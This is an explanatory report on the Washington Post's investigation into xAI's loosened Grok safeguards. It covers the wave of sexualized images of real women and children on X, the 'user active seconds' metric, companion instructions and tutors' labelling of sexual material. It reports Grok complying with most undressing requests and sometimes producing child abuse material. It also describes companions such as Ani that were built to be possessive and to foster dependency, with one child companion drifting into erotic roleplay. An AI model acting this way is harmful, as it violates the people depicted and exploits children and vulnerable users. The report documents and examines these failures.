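# The Washington Post report that Musk loosened Grok's safeguards, and the sexualized images that followed

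## What the Post reported, and the companies and products involved

On February 2, 2026, the Washington Post published an investigation into xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, and its chatbot Grok, which also makes and edits pictures. In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported that xAI had relaxed its limits on sexual material during a Musk-led push to make Grok more popular, and that managers had ignored staff warnings about the legal and ethical risks. They linked these decisions to the wave of sexualized images of real people that Grok produced the following winter.

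That wave was already international news. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that, from late December 2025, users of the social network X flooded Grok's account there with requests to alter real photos of women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or placing them in sexual positions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that has long criticized Musk, estimated that Grok made three million sexualized images in 11 days. The Post added an account of the months before the wave from people who had worked inside the companies.

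Siddiqui and colleagues described what Musk wanted from Grok and which warnings his managers disregarded. They wrote that he seemed to encourage the undressing in his posts on X, but they did not report that he had ordered anyone to let Grok undress real people. Some retellings went further. *Media report*, Knobloch's summary for the German technology site heise, said the deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) may have been intentional, a way to make X more interesting. The Post's evidence suggests only that the company wanted sexual content to hold users and went ahead despite the risk. It does not show whether anyone there intended the pictures of real people.

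### What the report rests on

Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and several people familiar with Musk's thinking. Some of these sources asked for anonymity because they feared professional retribution. Dodds, in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, went beyond the Post's wording by describing "at least seven anonymous former employees", which makes all of them anonymous. The Post article does not name any former employee of either company, but it does say that one was a manager, one worked with the image generator and one worked on audio recognition. The reporters usually say how many people made a claim, and the numbers are small. Two people described Musk's meetings about user time, three described xAI's original rule that staff should skip sexual material, and one gave the estimate of how often Grok agreed to undress someone.

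The documents are stronger evidence because they do not depend on anyone's memory. The reporters obtained a copy of a waiver that asked xAI's training staff to accept work with sexual content, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. They also obtained and verified source code from the Grok.com website that contained the instructions for Grok's AI companions. xAI designed these characters to keep users talking, in at least one case with open sexual flirtation. The documents are evidence of what xAI expected its staff to handle and how it wanted its companions to behave, but neither deals with editing photographs. The link to the pictures of real women in bikinis rests on the former employees' accounts and the order of events.

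A few people spoke on the record. David Thiel, former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, told the Post that Grok was "completely unlike" other image-altering services. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a son with Musk, said that Musk used to show her his messages to xAI's engineers and was "intimately involved" with Grok's programming and outputs. She had a rare view of Musk at work, but she was also fighting him for custody of their son and, as Dodds notes, suing xAI over sexualized images of herself, so her account needs support from other sources.

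Musk and xAI did not respond to a detailed request for comment, and X did not respond to a separate one, so the article relies on Musk's public statements in January for the company's side. He had said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts sometimes causes unexpected results, which the company fixes at once. His statements were about Grok's output and did not address what the former employees said about training, staffing and warnings.

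### Who owned what

Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. The next year he set up xAI as a separate company to compete with OpenAI and the other leading AI laboratories. xAI bought X on March 28, 2025, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. So during nearly everything in the Post's account, one corporate group owned both the maker of Grok and the network on which Grok's pictures spread.

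The two businesses remained separate legal entities within the group, each with its own staff. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a set of findings under Canada's privacy law for businesses, treats X Corp. as the operator of X and X.AI LLC as the developer of Grok. The Post also distinguished between the companies, reporting that safety teams at X worried about tools their sister company had built.

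SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then bought xAI. The purchase took effect on Monday, February 2, 2026, and O'Brien (2026) reported that SpaceX announced it that day, which was also when the Post published its investigation. Musk stayed in charge through both sales. SpaceX describes them as transactions "between entities under common control", an accounting term for deals in which the same owner controls the buyer and the company it buys. In June 2026, SpaceX expected Musk to keep about 82.4% of the votes after its planned sale of shares to the public.

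xAI has since changed its name twice. Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported the first change in July 2026. The second came in October, after President Donald Trump called for the term "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence". Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported that Musk said SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. The company, whose full name is now SpaceX Super Intelligence, is a subsidiary of SpaceX and owns X.

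News reports, including court coverage, still use the old name. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026) lists Musk, xAI and SpaceX as the defendants. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon are suing X and SpaceX. These companies all belong to the same group.

### Where a user could get an image from Grok

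Grok has an account on X that users can write to in public. The commentary *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* describes how the abuse worked there. A woman posted a photo of herself, a stranger replied asking Grok to "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the altered picture in the same thread, where she and everyone else could see it. Most image generators return the picture to the person who requested it, who must then take a further step to publish it, but Grok published the picture itself. In a letter calling for enforcement against xAI, the Consumer Federation of America (2026), a consumer group, accused the company of letting the account create such images "on command in a public feed".

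X also has its own editing tool, a button marked "Edit image", which uses Grok without users having to message the Grok account. Siddiqui and colleagues write that the merger of xAI's editing tools into X in December 2025 let anyone with an X account make AI pictures.

Outside X, Grok has a separate app and a website, Grok.com. Their image and video generator is called Grok Imagine. The Consumer Federation of America led 15 groups in a complaint about it in August 2025, months before the wave on X. The federation later wrote that the standalone app at that time "included friction for using real photos", meaning that users met some obstacle before altering a picture of an actual person. Images made in the app or on the website need not appear on X, so a count based on X posts, like the one by Conger and colleagues, leaves out those that users kept or shared elsewhere.

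These distinctions matter because the company restricted Grok in each place at different times and to different degrees, so a claim that Grok no longer undresses people could be true of the public account while still false of the app. On January 9, 2026, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers, but the "Edit image" button, the app and the website stayed open to everyone. Five days later, X's safety team announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The statement, as read out by a presenter on PBS, applied to "the Grok account on X globally". For the app, xAI promised a block only where such images are illegal, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make them in the app after the announcement.

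### Safeguards, and the kinds of image at issue

Safeguards, or guardrails, are the measures a company uses to stop an AI product from making prohibited content. They include written rules, choices about training data, filters that check requests or finished images, and the staff who oversee them. A company can loosen one and leave the rest in place. The Post's report that xAI rolled back guardrails on sexual material refers to several kinds of changes, and the evidence for each differs.

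Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. In the past, this was usually a private photograph that a former partner leaked, but an AI editor can produce such an image from an ordinary portrait on social media. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual imagery of children, and in many countries the legal definition includes AI-generated images. US officials used both terms for Grok's output. In *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images*, the D.C. Attorney General's office listed the demands that Schwalb and the attorneys general of 34 states and territories had made of xAI. They wanted the company to eliminate the NCII and CSAM that Grok had already made, act against the users responsible, and let everyone on X decide whether Grok may edit their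 content.

The term "sexualized image" covers pictures of a person in a sexual pose or revealing clothing, with or without nudity. Each group of researchers who counted such pictures defined the term differently, and their estimates are not counts of illegal images. The same caution applies to pictures of children. When the European Commission opened its investigation of X, it referred to "content that may amount to child sexual abuse material", which left the legal classification open.

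Many of the disputed pictures showed no nudity. A woman who wears a bikini to the beach has chosen what to wear and who sees her, but in the Grok edits a stranger made that choice for her, often after asking the chatbot to remove her clothes. The result appeared beneath her own photo for other people to enjoy or mock. The edits often changed more than clothing. Satter, Wang and Dastin, reporting for Reuters, described women and sometimes minors "edited into degrading or gruesome poses". One image of St. Clair showed her bent over in dental floss, and another showed her on fire. Her lawsuit, according to Dodds, includes a picture that a user made from a photo of her at 14.

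Legislators have found it hard to decide which images the law should cover. In April 2026, Canadian members of parliament amended a criminal-law bill to cover AI-generated images and "nearly nude" ones, but they rejected a proposal to add sexualized or humiliating scenes, such as transparent swimwear or a body covered in bruises. X named bikinis in its January announcement, so it accepted that an edit can be objectionable without nudity. Musk's best-known denial, that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, covers only nudity. An edit that put a clothed child in a bikini would not contradict it.

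### Timeline

- Spring 2025: xAI, which bought X on March 28, asks its training staff to sign the waiver.
- August 2025: Fifteen groups led by the Consumer Federation of America ask for an investigation of Grok Imagine.
- December 2025: xAI merges its image-editing tools into X, and late in the month the wave of undressing requests begins.
- January 9, 2026: X limits image-making by the public Grok account to paying subscribers.
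- January 14, 2026: X announces a block on edits that show real people in revealing clothing.
- February 2, 2026: The Post publishes its investigation, and SpaceX announces that it has bought xAI.
- June 11, 2026: The Privacy Commissioner of Canada publishes findings on X Corp. and X.AI LLC.
- October 4, 2026: Musk says that SpaceXAI, xAI's name since July, will become SpaceXSI.
- November 23, 2026: Scripps News, in *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026), reports suits by two state attorneys general, those of Virginia and Oregon.
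- December 1, 2026: Willis reports New Mexico's suit against Musk, xAI and SpaceX.

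## The drive for users: time spent, sexual companions and downloads

Few people used Grok at the start of 2025. xAI had released the first version in November 2023, but the chatbot had no app of its own for more than a year. According to *Grok Earned Almost as Much as ChatGPT in Its First Year*, an analysis by Appfigures, a firm that estimates app downloads and revenue, the iPhone app launched in a handful of countries at the end of December 2024, and the Android app followed in early February 2025. Downloads surged in April, when xAI made Grok free on X, but Siddiqui and colleagues report that the app was still dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps.

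The research firm Apptopia estimated that Grok had 1.6% of daily US chatbot-app users in January 2025 (Kantrowitz, 2026). ChatGPT had 69.1% of the app market that month, according to Apptopia data in Fortune (2026). By September 2025, Grok had 64 million monthly users and ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, according to Sherwood News's summary of New York Times reporting. The true gap was wider, because ChatGPT's weekly count leaves out people who visit only once or twice a month.

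Musk claimed that the major companies were colluding against Grok, and he sued Apple and OpenAI over its App Store ranking. He also had a financial reason to want more users. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the first amendment to its share-sale filing, reports that the AI business, which includes X, had an operating loss of about $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Other AI companies felt similar pressure. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, who once worked on responsible AI at Meta, told the Post that they were "trying to demonstrate that their user bases are really growing".

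In May 2025 Musk left the US DOGE Service, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that he then became a constant presence at xAI, sometimes slept there, and pressed staff to make Grok more popular. The article is unclear about when this began, since another passage describes him as visibly at work there by early spring. Managers advised some employees not to take vacations in late spring or early summer, and work regularly ran into nights and weekends.

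xAI tried more than sexual material to attract users. The Decoder's *Musk's xAI reports 64 million monthly Grok users, far behind ChatGPT*, which draws on the same New York Times reporting, describes how the company tried to make the chatbot "edgier", hoping for growth on X. Grok began producing antisemitic and racist replies, and several senior researchers left. So xAI had already loosened Grok to win users, and failed publicly, months before the undressing wave.

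### User active seconds

Musk championed a new metric called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting, according to two of the Post's sources. It was a detailed measure of how long people spent conversing with Grok. The Post's report does not give a formula, so it is unclear whether xAI added up everyone's time or averaged it per person, or when it stopped counting time for someone who had put the phone down.

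Musk had already used a similar measure in January 2024, when he promoted X's growth with a graph of total time spent on the platform. Robison (2024) called the metric unusual. The seven-day average was 360.7 billion seconds, or about 100 million hours.

Companies more often report monthly active users, which SpaceX defines as registered users who have interacted with Grok or X at least once in 30 days. A person who asks Grok one question in a month therefore counts the same as a person who talks to it for three hours every night, although measuring use in seconds would count the second person thousands of times more.

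The choice of metric can change a product. Suppose a company offers two versions of a chatbot to 1,000 people each, all of whom want to know how to get red wine out of a shirt. The first version answers and stops. Its users stay for an average of 40 seconds, or 40,000 seconds in total. The second gives the same answer, then asks whose party it was, tells a story and acts hurt when the user tries to leave. Half the people find this tiresome and delete the app at once, but the other 500 stay for ten minutes each, or 300,000 seconds in total. The first version keeps twice as many users, but people spend more than seven times as long on the second. A team that has to raise user active seconds would choose the second, although it gave nobody a better answer and lost 500 users.

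A chatbot could raise such a metric without sexual content, for example by being a good language tutor. But flirtation is an easy way to prolong a conversation, and a team working only to raise the metric would have no reason to prefer tutoring. Siddiqui and colleagues do not report that xAI tied anyone's pay or promotion to the metric, so how much pressure it put on individual teams remains unknown.

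The user active seconds metric also explains Grok's sexual companions better than it explains the undressing wave. A companion can talk with a user for hours. A request to put a stranger in a bikini takes a few seconds to type, and if the resulting pictures held people's attention, they did so mostly as people scrolled through X, not in conversation with Grok.

### Ani and the companion instructions

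Weeks after Musk's arrival, xAI released Ani, a risqué anime-style companion with big blue eyes, a lace choker and a sleeveless black dress. A companion is a chatbot with a lasting character, which has a name, an animated body, a voice and a temperament. Developers usually create the temperament with standing instructions that the software sends to the AI model with each user message. Users don't normally see these instructions. The ones that Siddiqui and colleagues found in Grok.com's code were of this kind.

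Most of the published lines concern attention. Ani was to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and possessive, and to shout expletives when jealous. The instructions for other companions were gentler but had the same aim. Under one, the character was to build a connection that would leave users "wanting more right now", and under another, to revive a flagging chat with "a fun question or a random story". Neither of these two instructions depends on sexual content.

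Separate instructions described Ani as "always a little horny" and told her not to be afraid to "go full Literotica", a reference to a website for erotic stories. The jealousy lines fall between these and the instructions meant to keep users talking, since they make sense mainly for a character who plays a girlfriend. The Post printed only extracts, so the full text may have a different balance. The article has no figures for how long people talked to Ani, so it is unclear whether the instructions kept them talking longer.

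These instructions could only affect a conversation already under way, but testers found other features that brought people back afterward. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, describes them in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers tests of Grok from November 2025 to January 22, 2026. The companions sent push notifications inviting users to resume conversations, including sexual scenarios. Users who kept up a "streak" of regular use unlocked clothing for the character. Time spent talking, and doing things the companion liked, raised the "relationship level".

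The testers also saw the behavior that the code specified. Companions were possessive, compared themselves with the user's real friends and presented themselves as more understanding than real people. Some claimed to think about the user between conversations. When a tester asked one to talk all night, it agreed at once. Users had to pay for full access to the companions, and Common Sense Media concluded that xAI's profit motive encouraged dependency.

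The group tested with accounts for ages 13 to 17, because Apple's store rated the app as suitable from 13. The Grok website did not check ages at all. The app asked for an age but did not verify it, so a teenager who entered an adult's birth date got the adult companions. A teenager who entered their real age got one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. In long conversations, Good Rudi began to answer in the adult characters' voices and engaged in erotic roleplay, even with the app's Kids Mode switched on. Failures in long conversations are a particular problem in a product built to prolong them.

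Common Sense Media supports its findings with examples rather than failure rates, so a parent cannot tell from them how often Good Rudi went wrong. But its testers did not use sophisticated tricks to get around safeguards, which makes the failures more relevant to ordinary use. The evidence of possessiveness is strong because the code and the test results came from separate investigations and are consistent.

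### Musk's posts about bikinis and growth

Requests to undress people were already spreading on X in late December 2025 when Musk joined in. On December 31 he shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed. Conger and colleagues write that interest in Grok's image editing "exploded" that day. They found that the Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images over nine days, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before.

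The posts worked as a product demonstration by the network's owner. Anyone who saw the bikini picture learned what Grok could do to a photograph and could request the same edit. Musk had joked with a picture of himself, but many of the people who followed his example used photographs of women without their consent.

It is harder to determine how much of the rise Musk caused. The trend had begun without him, and xAI had merged its editing tools into X only that month, so some growth was likely anyway. But the increase was about fourteenfold and began on the day of his posts, and his account was an obvious way for the joke to reach people who had missed it. It is for the courts to decide whether the posts also bear on what he intended.

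In January, as criticism grew, Musk kept posting about Grok's new model and its popularity. "Grok now hitting #1 on the App Store in one country after another!" he wrote, and he praised its "up-to-the-second information" as an advantage over competitors. He blamed slow responses on "heavy usage growth" and said more computers were coming online. In the posts that Siddiqui and colleagues quote, he did not credit the images for Grok's popularity.

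### Whether the images brought users

Grok gained users that month. The market research firm Sensor Tower found that average daily downloads worldwide were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same period of December, according to the Post. The app, once dozens of places behind ChatGPT, entered the top ten free apps in Apple's store. Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* (2026) ranks it ninth by downloads in Apple's store for all of January, with about seven million. It had not made the monthly top ten before. Appfigures also estimated that January was Grok's best month for revenue, at $17 million net.

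On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that a four-day surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. Conger and colleagues point out that he did not mention the images. His claim covered all of X, where any large news story can raise traffic, and he was describing a product he ran.

The timing suggests that the images helped drive downloads. Kantrowitz notes that downloads surged just as news broke that Grok would undress people on request. But people could use the Grok account on X, where the wave of images appeared, without downloading anything. They had more reason to turn to the app in the second week of January, when X limited image-making by that account to paying subscribers but left the app open to everyone. Sensor Tower's published average covers days before and after that change, so daily figures would be needed to show whether downloads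 jumped again afterward.

Publicity is a simpler explanation, and it is hard to separate from the first. The controversy put Grok in the news around the world. Some people presumably installed the app to make such pictures, some out of curiosity, and some because they had just learned it existed, but download counts don't distinguish between these motives. Siddiqui and colleagues themselves attribute the early-January rankings to the attention the controversy brought.

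A new Grok model, which Musk was promoting at the time, may also have helped. Appfigures observes that new models tend to bring in new users, though it made that point about ChatGPT, which had its own biggest month ever in January, with 56 million downloads. The season explains less, because downloads of the world's ten leading apps rose only 6% after a December dip, a small fraction of Grok's increase.

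Grok's growth before the wave is the best check on all these explanations. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share* (2026) gives Apptopia's estimates of its US share: 1.9% in January 2025, 14% in December and 17.8% in January 2026. About three quarters of the year's gain had therefore come by December. The share had already been rising quickly, by about 1.1 percentage points a month, but something sped that up to 3.8 points in January.

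That climb was part of a wider change in the market. In the year to January 2026, ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3%, while Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to Fortune. Many people were trying alternatives to ChatGPT, and Grok would probably have gained some of them with or without the scandal. Estimates from Similarweb, another data firm, are consistent with this. AIgazine (2026), a minor site that relayed them, reported that Grok's monthly users rose from about 47 million in December to just over 60 million in January, the fourth monthly increase in a row.

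On this evidence, the images and the uproar over them probably gave Grok a real but secondary boost, since it had already become a sizable competitor during 2025. No published figure separates people who came for the images from those who came because of the headlines.

### Later usage figures

The number of users did not fall back after the wave passed. SpaceX counted 89 million monthly users of Grok's AI features at the end of 2025 and 117 million on March 31, 2026, a 31% increase. Each count covers the preceding 30 days, so the second starts in early March, more than six weeks after X announced its block on revealing edits of real people. SpaceX's totals are higher than Similarweb's because the two firms count differently, so only the change within each series is very informative.

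The increase also looks less dramatic beside the earlier trend. If the 64 million users reported in September 2025 were counted in the same way, Grok had been adding roughly six million a month before the new year and added about nine million a month after it. The filing's user totals include anyone who visited once in 30 days, so they don't measure whether people were spending more time with Grok, which was what Musk had wanted to know.

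Few Americans were paying for Grok. Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI effort is flopping*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, cites a Recon Analytics survey of more than 260,000 US consumers and workers who use AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 0.174% said they paid for Grok, compared with 0.173% a year earlier. The survey is consistent with the record revenue in January, which came from customers worldwide in a single month, but it suggests that the attention brought few lasting US subscribers.

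More recent growth has come from Grok Bot, an agent launched in August 2026 that carries out tasks such as drafting emails and processing invoices. According to *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the agent had 800,000 paid weekly users in October, twice as many as in September. Businesses were the fastest-growing group of customers, so these numbers are weak evidence of whether the people who installed Grok in January kept using it. Musk told analysts that customers were using the agent more each week, but he later wrote that the cost of serving it had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". Longer use requires more computing power, and subscribers do not necessarily pay more for it.

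## How xAI's training staff came to work on sexual material

The instructions for Ani in Grok.com's code could work only on a model able to hold that kind of conversation, and xAI's human data team helped train Grok to do so. Its members, whom xAI calls AI tutors, label and correct Grok's outputs so that engineers can train the model on the results. In September 2025 it was the largest team at xAI, according to Business Recorder's *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025). Most public information about the tutors' contact with sexual material comes from two sets of interviews, one published by Business Insider that month and the other by the Post in February 2026.

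### How labelling changes a model

A chatbot first learns from an enormous amount of text, and an image generator from captioned pictures. Both can then produce a lot that their developers don't want, so developers later use human labelling to steer them.

Software selects a sample of the chatbot's output, perhaps a user's question with two different answers, and puts it in a tutor's queue. The tutor chooses the better answer, marks what is wrong with it or writes a new one. Engineers then combine thousands of these judgments into training data. In one common method, they train a second model to predict which answers tutors will prefer, then adjust the chatbot's internal numbers so that its answers score higher with that model. After the new version goes out to users, the team samples its output again.

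The labels used to train an image generator are often descriptions. A tutor might write that a picture shows a woman in a red coat, lit from behind by a streetlamp. The model learns from many such pairs which words go with which shapes and colors, and can then draw a red coat on request. In *Image & Video Tutor*, an undated job advertisement, xAI asks for people with film experience whose labels will capture "visual nuances". Because the model generalizes from its examples, the labels can affect what Grok does when a stranger uploads a photograph of a particular woman, even if no tutor has seen that photograph.

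If a team samples 1,000 requests, 100 of them for sexual pictures, and the tutors skip those 100, the model learns only from the other 900. Without practice or correction on sexual pictures, it will probably stay bad at drawing them, but it also isn't trained to refuse them. Whether it produces the next one requested depends on its earlier training and on any filters around it.

The tutors could instead label all 100 requests, and they would see the same upsetting pictures whichever responses they marked as best. If they chose the most realistic nude each time, the next version would make nudes more readily and make them better, while choosing refusals would lead it to decline more often.

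Labelling sexual material is therefore weak evidence of what a company wants its model to do, unless one also knows which responses the tutors rewarded. xAI's job advertisements describe very different aims in similar words. In the *Safety Tutor* advertisement, xAI says the labels are meant to help AI "detect and resist unsafe behaviors". In another, it wants tutors who specialize in personality to make Grok "more relatable and entertaining", also through data annotation.

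### The waiver and the recruiting note

Weeks before Musk officially left government in the spring of 2025, members of the human data team received a waiver that the Post later obtained. Signing it meant pledging to work with profane content, including sexual material. It included a warning that their jobs would expose them to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content", which might traumatize them or cause them "psychological stress".

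Siddiqui and colleagues report that the waiver alarmed some of the tutors. xAI had hired them to shape how Grok responds to users, and said on its website that it was founded "to accelerate human scientific discovery". The tutors wondered whether the company was now willing to produce whatever might attract and keep users. They were inferring a motive, since the lines the Post quotes from the waiver give no reason for the new work. Their later experience made the inference more plausible.

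On its own, though, the waiver has an innocent explanation. Such warnings are normal in content moderation, the work of reviewing material that may break a platform's rules. Moderators may have to look at evidence of child abuse, and the warning lets candidates turn the job down. For example, xAI's *Senior Analyst* (2026), an advertisement for a specialist in child sexual exploitation, warns of exposure to "pornography, and other graphic images". The analyst's labels are supposed to help Grok enforce the company's rules, so the warning doesn't suggest a plan to have Grok produce such material.

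Tutors on ordinary projects also need a warning, because users can type anything. A tutor may correct an answer about the Roman army and then find a pornographic story in the next item. *Elon Musk's xAI under fire as Grok chatbot linked to sexually explicit* (2025), the Indian news site Storyboard18's summary of the Business Insider investigation, reports that many xAI workers had signed agreements about disturbing content. According to the summary, these covered general annotation as well as adult projects because explicit requests could turn up unpredictably. If the Post's waiver was one of these agreements, it would have made sense even at a company that wanted Grok to refuse every sexual request.

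The analyst is warned about the pornography before applying, but the tutors received their waiver after taking a job that they had understood differently, when refusing to sign might have cost them their income. Siddiqui and colleagues do not report what happened to anyone who refused, and the lines they quote from the waiver do not mention counseling, limits on exposure or a right to move to other work. A waiver like this also protects the employer, who can later show that a distressed worker knew the risks. The quoted lines do not show whether the tutors gave up any right to sue.

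Soon after Musk's return, xAI's human resources department sent the human data team a note telling them to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable working with explicit material. This was fairer to candidates than raising the question after they were hired. It also suggests that xAI expected the work to continue, because a company has little reason to screen recruits for a task it is about to stop.

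### From skipping to labelling

xAI had originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material. Three of the Post's sources described this rule, and they gave the reason for it: the company wanted to avoid teaching the chatbot how to make such content. So xAI had understood the risk in labelling before it changed course.

Two people said the rule had changed by summer 2025. One, who worked with the image generator, had heard that labeling AI-made nude images of people was now allowed. An employee who worked on Grok's audio recognition said the team regularly trained it on sexually explicit conversations and sometimes on depictions of sexual violence. A manager said the team received a stream of sexual audio in the months after the waiver, including lewd conversations between people in Tesla cars and the cars' built-in chatbot.

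There is better evidence for why staff worked on the audio than for the images. The manager connected the recordings with an effort to train Grok to take part in such conversations, which fits the companions that xAI released that summer. The image worker said only that labelling nudes had become acceptable. xAI could have used those labels to train the generator to draw nudes or to train a filter to catch them, and the Post does not report what instructions the labellers received.

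Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI faced internal controversy over 'Project Rabbit'* relays claims from Business Insider's interviews that xAI asked employees to transcribe explicit conversations and read semi-pornographic scripts. "It was basically audio porn," one former employee said. Transcription has an ordinary use, because a voice assistant has to understand whatever people say to it, including obscenities. Reading a script aloud creates new sexual speech for the model to learn from. Such recordings can also improve speech recognition, but together with the manager's account they suggest xAI wanted Grok to talk this way as well as understand it.

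xAI may also have found the old rule costly. Lee (2026), in *Over half of traffic to Musk's AI Grok is adult content*, relays a report by the technology publication The Information, in which two former employees said that more than half of Grok's traffic involved pornographic images and videos, adult role-play or similar material. Even the model that xAI sells for writing computer code received many such requests, apparently because it was cheaper to use. If the same was true in 2025, tutors who skipped sexual material would have had to set aside half of a random sample, and Grok would have had no human correction on its most common use. The estimate dates from June 2026, however, after a year in which xAI had courted exactly these users, so the share may have been much lower when the rule changed.

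### The order of events

The waiver warned xAI's tutors about sexual content while Musk still held his government post in Washington. Some of the work on companions had also begun by then. MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes a staff meeting in April 2025. A company lawyer told employees that xAI was developing avatars for users to talk to, and that it would need biometric data, meaning measurements of people's bodies, to teach the avatars to look and act human.

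These dates do not clear Musk of responsibility. He controlled xAI throughout and could give orders from outside the office, and MediaPost reports that he was heavily invested in Ani's design. The waiver may also have come after his first weeks back, if he was already visibly at work at xAI by early spring, as one passage in the Post says. The article does not give the waiver's exact date, which might settle whether it came before or after his return.

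The recruiting note fits more easily with Musk's push for user time, because the Post places it soon after his return. The new labelling rule had taken effect by summer, and may have done so as early as spring. These dates are consistent with Musk speeding up work already under way, and make it unlikely that the work began only once he was at xAI full-time. Nobody in the Post's account describes him ordering the waiver or the rule change.

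### The estimate that Grok complied 90 percent of the time

From the spring of 2025 onward, the worker on the image generator often came across requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. This is the only figure from inside xAI on how often Grok complied.

The number comes from memory, and the Post does not say how many requests it covers or over what period. It is also unclear what counted as compliance. A picture of a woman in a bikini and a picture of her naked might both have qualified, though a filter might have allowed one and blocked the other.

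The way requests reached the worker could also have inflated the figure. Someone who labels pictures mostly sees requests that produced a picture, because a refusal leaves little to label. If Grok granted 600 of 1,000 requests to undress someone, and the labelling queue included all 600 pictures but only 67 of the 400 refusals, the worker would see Grok comply in 600 of 667 cases, or 90%, although the true rate was 60%. The figure could instead be too low if xAI mainly sent tutors cases that had gone wrong and counted refusals among them, but a queue for image work seems more likely to favor images.

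Even so, a person who regularly handled these requests would be unlikely to mistake a rare failure for the usual result. The estimate is decent evidence that Grok often complied in the months before the winter wave. Public complaints lend it some support, since users were already objecting to Grok's edits of real women, and one post about the edits in June 2025 drew more than 27 million views. The estimate can't be used as a rate for December or January, when xAI had different tools in place and far more people were using them.

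The timing also limits how much the new labelling rule can explain, because labels affect only later versions of a model. If Grok was already undressing people in the spring, it had learned to do so from earlier training, and labels from that summer could at most have made it better at the task or more likely to comply. The lack of example refusals may have mattered as much as the added nudes, since tutors who skipped every sexual request under the old rule would never have taught Grok to refuse one.

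Musk's remark about "adversarial hacking" is hard to apply to these requests. A user who has to trick a chatbot usually fails several times first, while a compliance rate near 90% would mean that most users could simply ask. But Musk was defending Grok's record on illegal content, and the worker's estimate covers undressing in general, without separating the illegal cases.

### Child abuse material in the tutors' queues

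Business Insider interviewed about 30 current and former xAI workers, and 12 said they had encountered sexually explicit material, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The interviewees were not a random sample, so this proportion can't be applied to all tutors. Some users had asked for pornographic images of children or sexual stories about minors. Staff said Grok had sometimes produced CSAM in response.

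Those accounts were public more than three months before Musk said that he was not aware of any naked underage images from Grok. Some of xAI's workers had therefore reported a problem of this kind well before the wave of sexualized images on X. The accounts do not necessarily contradict Musk, because his statement was about his own knowledge and about images, and Storyboard18's summary does not specify whether Grok produced pictures or text.

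xAI did have a procedure. Workers told Business Insider that they had instructions to flag CSAM and other illegal content in an internal system, which would quarantine it and keep it out of future training data. Later they also had to report each case to a manager. A quarantine like this prevents an abusive output from becoming an example for the next version to copy. It depends on a tutor seeing the item and recognizing what it is, however, and tutors see only a sample of what Grok makes.

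Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that a proposed class action in a California federal court accuses xAI of recycling nonconsensual sexual images, including CSAM, to train Grok and generate more of them. The workers' description of the quarantine is evidence against a deliberate policy of training on child abuse material. It is weaker evidence that no such material was used, because images that no tutor flagged could still have entered the training data. It also doesn't show what xAI did with sexualized pictures of real adults, which a tutor might not have considered illegal.

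Allowing some sexual content makes the tutors' judgments harder. When adult nudity is permitted, tutors can't simply reject every nude image and have to decide whether an invented person looks like a woman of 19 or a girl of 16. Repeated mistakes will teach the model the wrong boundary. Fallon McNulty of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child abuse material, told Business Insider that companies which allow sexual content need very strong measures "so that absolutely nothing related to children can come out".

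Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* adds that xAI filed no reports with NCMEC for 2024, while OpenAI and Anthropic did report AI-generated material. NCMEC received 67,000 reports involving generative AI that year. xAI may have found nothing to report, or it may not have been looking properly. Grok had far fewer users in 2024, and xAI's figure for that year doesn't show whether it reported what its tutors flagged in 2025.

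### The effect on the workers

Several people described distress to Business Insider, and two of them had experienced roughly what the waiver warned of. One, who had quit because of the amount of upsetting material, said the job took "thick skin" and felt bad even so. The other said the work "actually made me sick" and was shocked by how many people were looking for such things.

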